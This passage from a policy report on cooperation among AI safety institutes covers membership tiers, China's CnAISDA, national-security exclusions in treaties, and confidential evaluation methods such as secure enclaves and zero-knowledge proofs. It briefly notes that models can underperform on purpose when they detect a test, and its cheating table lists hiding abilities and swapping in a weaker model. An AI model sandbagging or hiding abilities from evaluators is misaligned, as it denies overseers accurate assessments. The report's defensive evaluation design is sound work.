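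Two governments can still agree on measurement, such as how to count a model's successful break-ins, without agreeing how many are too many or what to do about them. In 2024, CSIS described this arrangement as a common measuring stick on which each country picks its own level of acceptable risk. Adan and colleagues likewise advised the Network not to take up the question of acceptable risk, because it depends more on values than on evidence.

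When the Network took its new name in December 2025, its members did not say they were setting those questions aside, so doing so may be an effect of the change rather than its purpose. Either way, the narrower focus has drawbacks. Members that agree only on how to measure have no common threshold at which they must warn each other. They also still have to choose what to measure, and a government that dislikes a subject can argue that the methods for measuring it are not ready.

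### Membership tiers and China

An institute can share more with a group if it has chosen the group carefully. Adan and colleagues proposed that the Network sort participants into three tiers:

- **Core members** would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shares, so they would need strong cybersecurity.
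- **Associate members** would be countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, or whose security or politics worries the core members. They could join working groups and use some shared resources, but not vote.
- **Observers** could include companies, universities, international organisations and other governments. They would advise particular working groups.

The proposal would limit membership and also restrict some sharing to a smaller group of core members. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the Network as a whole early access to unreleased models, partly because some members have weaker cybersecurity than Britain and the United States. They thought methods for testing national security risks might best stay among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

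The core members would set the boundaries between tiers, and a country that disliked its place would have nobody to appeal to. Written criteria would still be an improvement, because an applicant could at least show that it met them. In 2024, Adan and colleagues found that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions.

China is the hardest case. Adan and colleagues suggested making it an associate member, or admitting particular Chinese scientists and research centres as observers if members did not want its government to take part. They cited the Bletchley Park summit, where the hosts invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. At that time China had no national body that claimed to be an AI safety institute.

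China got an AI safety institute in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) held its launch alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe it. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award.

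As of June 2025, CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It did not seem set up to test models itself, although some of its members test them, including for dangerous chemical knowledge. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim to have government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. They thought Beijing's main motive was probably to take part in global discussions, though several of the people involved seemed sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

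CnAISDA would not fit neatly into the proposed tiers. A foreign institute that sent it a confidential result could not be sure whether it was dealing with academics or with the Chinese state. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is under the industry ministry and has a branch serving the military industry, whose work includes testing and converting the products of military-civilian innovation. American officials would be unlikely to accept assurances that only the academics would see a cyber test.

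Those are good reasons to keep CnAISDA away from elicitation methods and unreleased models, but much weaker reasons to exclude it from discussions about test logs or the definition of an incident, which the Network publishes or could publish. Because China is absent, Chinese evaluators don't help write practices that Chinese developers might otherwise adopt. Singer and colleagues saw CnAISDA as a sign that Beijing was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN, the forum it usually prefers. The bilateral dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 gives their governments another place to talk, but it doesn't help the Network's other members talk to China.

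### One cyber test with three uses

All these methods work best for subjects with clear boundaries, which cyber testing lacks. Suppose an institute has a model attack a simulated hospital network 100 times, and the model takes control 30 times. A hospital can use the logs to see which weaknesses to fix. A defence ministry can use them to protect military hospitals and perhaps its bases. An intelligence agency can use them to choose a model for breaking into another party's network and to learn which instructions work best.

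According to the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's convention, the security exception applies to a dual-use system "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, and the convention covers the system's other uses. This works reasonably well for a camera system that police and soldiers use on different days, but badly for the hospital test. The test is one activity with one set of logs, so a government could truthfully say that all of it relates to national security.

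The AI Act's wording has the opposite result because one civilian purpose is enough to keep a system under the Act. Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers that serve both markets to develop at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not have to. An institute could likewise write two reports on the hospital test, but the people who ran the test would know the contents of both.

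The UN panel could presumably discuss the 30 successes as evidence of what criminals might do. It could not discuss what they imply for war, even though the model and the network would be the same.

The Court of Justice has tried to distinguish national security from public security, which EU law does regulate. Both involve serious threats to society and the state. As Vogiatzoglou reads the case law, threats to national security are severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. On that reading, a finding that a model can break into hospitals concerns public security, but a report that a hostile state is about to use the model against particular hospitals concerns national security. This is a sensible way to sort warnings, but it would not help an institute label a test in advance, because the testers do not yet know what they will find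 or who will exploit it.

Another reason purpose is a poor boundary is that it can change after a country shares the information. If Britain sent the hospital logs to a partner's health ministry, the ministry might pass them to an intelligence agency in the same government. A clause excluding military work would not stop this. Originator control might prevent it, if the partner respected it.

### Do exclusions make agreement possible?

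The case for exclusions is that states would otherwise refuse to sign. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the convention's exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". Non-European states, including Israel, Japan and the United States, took part in the negotiations. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's scope makes sense only in light of how states negotiated it. A government can accept rules for its welfare offices and police if it knows that other countries cannot question its intelligence service. The exemption removes the duty to apply the convention to security work, but a party may still choose to do so.

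Critics answer that the exemption removes the duty where people need it most. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". This slightly overstates it, because security activities must still respect international law, though the convention adds nothing to the law that already bound them. Vogiatzoglou reports that civil society groups have the same fear about the AI Act and expect governments to stretch "national security" to cover areas such as border control. The member states have no common definition of the term that would prevent this.

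Two comparisons suggest that states do not always need such a broad exclusion, although nobody can know what they would have signed without one. The EU's governments accepted the word "exclusively" in the AI Act, although they could have asked for the broader "related to". And the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, does not exclude national security. States may restrict many of its rights for security reasons, but they must show that the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. They have accepted this for decades, which weakens the case that an AI treaty had to exclude national security.

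The evidence that exclusions lead to commitments is also limited so far. Article 3 helped to attract 21 signatures, but in two years only the EU has ratified the convention.

The objection is stronger for AI safety institutes than for a general human rights treaty. A government can exclude national security from rules on AI in welfare or hiring and still cover most of the subject. But the British institute now exists mainly to study threats to national security, and the American institute's main concerns include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If the two copied the convention's national security clause into an agreement on sharing test results, either could withhold almost any result the other had a serious reason to want.

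## Ways to cooperate without disclosing secrets

An institute can sometimes let a partner rely on a finding without disclosing the secrets behind it. If British testers discover that a model can break into hospital networks, Japanese officials need good reason to believe them before warning their own hospitals, but they do not need the model or the details of the attack. The table lists several ways institutes could provide that reason, with "partner" meaning whoever wants to rely on the finding.

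| Method | What the partner learns | What stays hidden | What the partner takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results without methods | A score or a judgement | The model, questions, prompts and logs | The tester's skill and honesty |
| Tests sent to the model's owner | The model's answers | The model, but not the partner's questions | That the owner ran the right model and did not keep the questions |
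| Visiting testers | Whatever its staff see on site | Whatever the owner keeps out of their sight | That the owner's machines run the right model and keep no copies |
| A third-party evaluator | The evaluator's findings | Each side's secrets, from the other side | The evaluator's skill, honesty and security |
| Protected hardware | The output both sides agreed on | The model and the questions | The chip maker and the software |
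| Cryptographic proof | A result, with proof that a fixed model produced it | The model, but not the questions | That the owner chose the right model |

### Results without methods

The simplest method is to share only the conclusions of a secret test. The tester removes the questions, prompts and logs from the report before sending it. The National Security Agency's December 2026 warning about weak cryptography worked this way.

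The partner can partly check the tester's skill without seeing the test questions. If the tester also runs its secret test on two open-weight models that the partner knows well, the partner can see whether the scores rank them sensibly. The tester can also send a hash of the full report. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone can compute from a file, and it changes completely if the file changes. If the tester declassifies the report years later, the partner can use the hash to confirm that nobody has rewritten it.

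Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which the international association FIRST maintains, to mark how widely a message may be shared. The sender labels each message with a colour. Red means that only the people addressed may read it. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version excludes clients. Green lets them share it with their professional community, and clear lets them share it with anyone. A recipient who wants to share it more widely has to ask the sender.

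Incident-response teams around the world use these labels so that they don't have to negotiate how each warning may be shared. If the British institute marked a summary amber, the Singaporean institute would know that it could share the summary with the organisations it serves but not publish it.

The labels are not legally binding, and the recipient still sees everything that is shared. They therefore work better for sharing a warning about a software flaw than for sharing an elicitation method, which stays dangerous for longer. They also cannot override a classification or a developer's contract.

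### Taking the test to the model

A partner that does not want to rely on someone else's assurances can send its own test questions to the model's owner. The owner runs them and returns the answers, so the weights never leave the owner's computers. Testing over the internet is similar, because the owner's servers receive the questions in readable form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access, since testers see only the inputs and outputs, and describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations.

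A model owner that has seen the test questions could train its next model on them, either deliberately or because records of the test slip into the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A contract or a promise to keep no logs reduces the risk, but the tester cannot check from outside whether the owner complies. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. A tester that can keep writing new questions can treat each one as used up once it has been sent, but this does not help if the questions are classified.

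The tester's staff can instead travel to the model. They work in a room cut off from outside networks and leave with only the results both sides agree to release. They can reword a question if the model misunderstands it. But they type into the owner's machines, so they still have to trust that those machines keep no copy of the questions and that the right model is answering.

The owner also has to trust the visitors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of different kinds of access. Letting testers read a model's internal workings carries a high risk of both theft and accidental exposure, while only letting them ask it questions carries a medium risk of theft and a low risk of accidental exposure. The ratings are for private evaluators, but a government visitor with the same access could leak the same things.

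American and Soviet scientists managed visits of this kind in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. At the Soviet test site, the Americans lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the Americans could calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened, without having to examine the bomb. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules for a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that year, 16 years after they had signed it.

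Visits to test a model would be less conclusive than visits to measure an explosion. Any competent team should get roughly the same figure for an explosion's size, but a model's score depends heavily on how well the testers question it. Some models can also underperform on purpose when they detect a test.

### A third party in the middle

A developer and a tester who won't show each other their secrets can both share them with an evaluator they trust. The developer sends the model, the tester sends the questions, and the evaluator runs the test, reports the score and deletes what it received. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "clean teams" for people who see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

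The two owners learn only the score, but a thief who broke into the evaluator's computers could take both secrets. The owners also cannot easily confirm that the evaluator has deleted its copies.

Developers have good reason not to send out their best models on these terms. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and that the complete model ended up on a public file-sharing network. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form just to keep a test secret.

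Governments would also have to find an evaluator they both trust. A private evaluator's home government may be able to pressure it, and its staff would need clearances to read state secrets. An international body might be more neutral, but someone would first have to set it up and give it a secure laboratory.

### Protected hardware

Protected hardware can do part of the evaluator's job. A secure enclave is an isolated computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read the data in it. Before anyone sends it a secret, the enclave produces an attestation, which is a signed record of the software it has loaded. The signature depends on a secret number the manufacturer built into the chip, and outsiders can check it against the manufacturer's certificates.

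Trask and colleagues describe a test in which the model's owner never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model:

1. The two sides agree on the test, and one of them starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
2. Each side checks the attestation against the software it expects.
3. The owner uploads the weights and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
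4. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two have agreed on.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published on 27 August, announced Google DeepMind's trial of the method. The non-profit AVERI tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The Singaporean institute tested it for harmful content specific to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions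 or the answers. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that managed the exchange. It had run a trial with Anthropic and the British institute in 2024, but there were no secrets to protect, because that trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of public data.

The testers still had to trust Google a good deal. Google could not run the model using only open-source components, so outsiders could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to compare with the attestation, which Google's own service signed and verified. An enclave is normally safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against its users. In this trial, Google also owned the model, so it had an obvious interest in the questions. A sceptical institute would want to use another company's cloud.

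The technology is also not ready for the largest models. Flash Lite, which Google had released in 2025, ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says current enclaves are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Enclaves also give limited protection against an expert with physical access to the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that trustworthy output from one chip may not give auditors enough information when a developer uses many.

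The software around an enclave can have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a feature that processes users' messages in enclaves. The auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed them all.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that ran in an enclave on ordinary processors and produced fewer than 2 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Trask and colleagues estimated that enclaves on newer chips add less than 5 percent to the computing required, and found that legal agreements and code review now cause most of the delay. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, is working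 with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and owners of sensitive data.

Nuclear inspectors have a simpler device for the same purpose, called an information barrier. An inspector who wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead can measure the radiation coming through its walls, but the full measurement could reveal the weapon's design. The barrier is a box of electronics that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed values and lights a green or a red lamp. The host worries that the box contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that it is rigged to always show green. They can address both worries by designing the box together, building several copies, and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart and check.

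The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed prototype inspection equipment between 1996 and 2002, but never used it to verify that either country was dismantling its nuclear weapons. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together, so Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, could help design the equipment for inspecting them.

Two governments could choose their enclave hardware at random in the same way. But experts have no agreed signature for a dangerous model, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation everywhere. Inspectors can also tag and count warheads, while the owner of a model can submit one copy for testing and change another the next day.

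Reviewing each other's code resembles the inspections under the Open Skies Treaty. Bucknall and colleagues note that a country could inspect a foreign observation aircraft and its sensors before takeoff, or supply its own aircraft. Members made more than 1,500 flights, with cameras that could show objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to recognise a tank but not to study its equipment. Institutes can likewise agree how much detail a test reveals. However, limiting a model's output is less reliable than lowering a camera's resolution, which blurs everything in the picture, because even one short sentence from a model can contain a dangerous instruction. To be safe, the enclave may have to release only a score and none of the model's answers.

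### Cryptographic proofs

A partner that does not trust the chip maker could ask for a mathematical proof instead. With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the idea to audits. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a digital seal that fixes the weights without showing them. Only then does the auditor choose the questions. The owner runs the model and proves that

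v = L(f(θ, S))

where θ is the sealed weights, S is the auditor's questions, f is the model's computation, L is the rule that turns the output into a score and v is the score. If the owner swapped the weights after seeing the questions, the proof would almost certainly fail.

The owner cannot prepare the model for the questions, but it does see them. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a similar system that hides the weights from the auditor but lets the provider read the auditor's input. Proofs of this kind therefore suit cases where only the model needs to stay secret. In principle, engineers could hide the questions too by combining these proofs with techniques for computing on encrypted data.

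Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that, among systems that report a comparison, producing a proof takes roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model. *Sable* (2026) gives proving times per parameter and token, which imply that proving a 1,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about six and a half minutes with zkLLM, an older system, and about seven seconds with FlashProve, a newer one. However, the two rates come from different hardware and different kinds of model.

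*AViD Workshop 2026* considers real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years, but for now they are less mature than enclaves. Liang and colleagues measured proving times on a model's main operations rather than in a live audit between two organisations.

### Secret questions and a model that cannot leave the country

Suppose institute A has 200 secret questions about attacking the control systems of power stations, and it is not allowed to show them to institute B. B has a model that it is not allowed to export. A cryptographic proof would reveal the questions to B, so the institutes choose a secure enclave in B's country.

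A's security agency agrees that A may send the questions there in encrypted form. B's export officials confirm that A may receive the score. Both sides need to ask in advance because an order as broad as the American directive of June 2026 could forbid even this limited exchange.

Before the run, A sends B a hash of the questions and the answer key, and B sends A a hash of the weights, so each can tell if the other later changes its file. Both sides then inspect the software, check the attestation and upload their files. The model answers 124 questions correctly, and the enclave releases that number and deletes the rest. A whole number between 0 and 200 carries less than 8 bits of information, far too little to contain a useful part of the model.

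| How someone could cheat | Check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B loads a weaker model | Compare the hash with that of the model B later releases | B never releases the model it really uses |
| B trains the model to fail such questions | Test related skills, and retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities | The model still hides the ability |
| B plants code that copies the questions | Allow only approved functions | The approved software has a flaw |
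| B opens the machine to read its memory | Seal the machine and have both sides guard it | An expert breaks in without leaving a trace |
| A marks wrong answers as correct | Have a neutral expert check a random sample | The errors lie outside the sample |
| A repeats the test with small changes to learn individual answers | Fix the number of runs in advance | Little, if only the total comes out |

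B has a strong motive to load a weaker model, because a low score makes its model look safe. The hash shows that B has not changed the file, but not that B submitted the right one. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes the score together with the model's hash, and later users can get proof that the model they are using is the one the auditors tested. This helps if the model is on the market, but not if B's government keeps it for itself.

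A might want to exaggerate the danger, perhaps to justify restrictions on B's companies. An expert could look for errors in A's answer key by checking 20 of its 200 questions at random. If 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is about 89 percent. The expert would need a clearance from A's government and the trust of B's government, so the institutes still need a person they both trust.

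B also has a reason to limit the number of runs. If A ran the test with all 200 questions and then again with 199, the difference in scores could show whether the model got the missing question right. With enough runs, A could work out which attacks the model can correctly answer questions about.

An honest mistake can also go unnoticed when the enclave releases only a single number. In Schnabl and colleagues' trial, a model scored 51 percent on a general knowledge test, but 57 percent once they left out answers their software could not read. A and B should therefore have the enclave also release the number of unreadable answers. That count would reveal almost nothing more about either secret, and A would know whether to trust the 124.

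### A test that a government cannot repeat

The enclave solves much of A's confidentiality problem but does little for its strategic autonomy. If B's next model alarms A's government, A needs B's agreement to run the test again, and B's government can forbid it. If B is hosting the enclave, it can switch the machine off halfway through. The Open Skies Treaty had the same weakness. It set rules on aircraft and sensors, but members could still withdraw, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia did in 2021.

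Protected hardware can also create a new dependence, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the leading chips with these features, are all American. A Japanese institute could test an American model without trusting its developer, but it would have to trust an American chip maker's keys and certificates. A Chinese institute would probably refuse. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. They concede that this makes a leak more likely, because an attacker would need to break only one of the systems.

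In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues look for ways to rely less on the chips. States could attach devices to monitor the data passing between chips, measure how much power a data centre uses, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. They could also use small computing clusters, guarded by both sides, to analyse some of the evidence. The paper concludes that states could eventually check compliance with AI rules in six largely independent ways, but engineers have yet to build many of the technologies or test them against determined attackers.

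Even with perfect hardware, a government might not accept the result of a test it cannot read. According to CEPA, governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. Proof that an American model scored 62 percent on a secret American test would not satisfy them, because they would still be relying on the Americans to have asked the right questions. An institute keeps more of its independence if it brings its own questions, as Singapore did, and employs people who can write new ones, though it still needs permission from the model's owner to use them.
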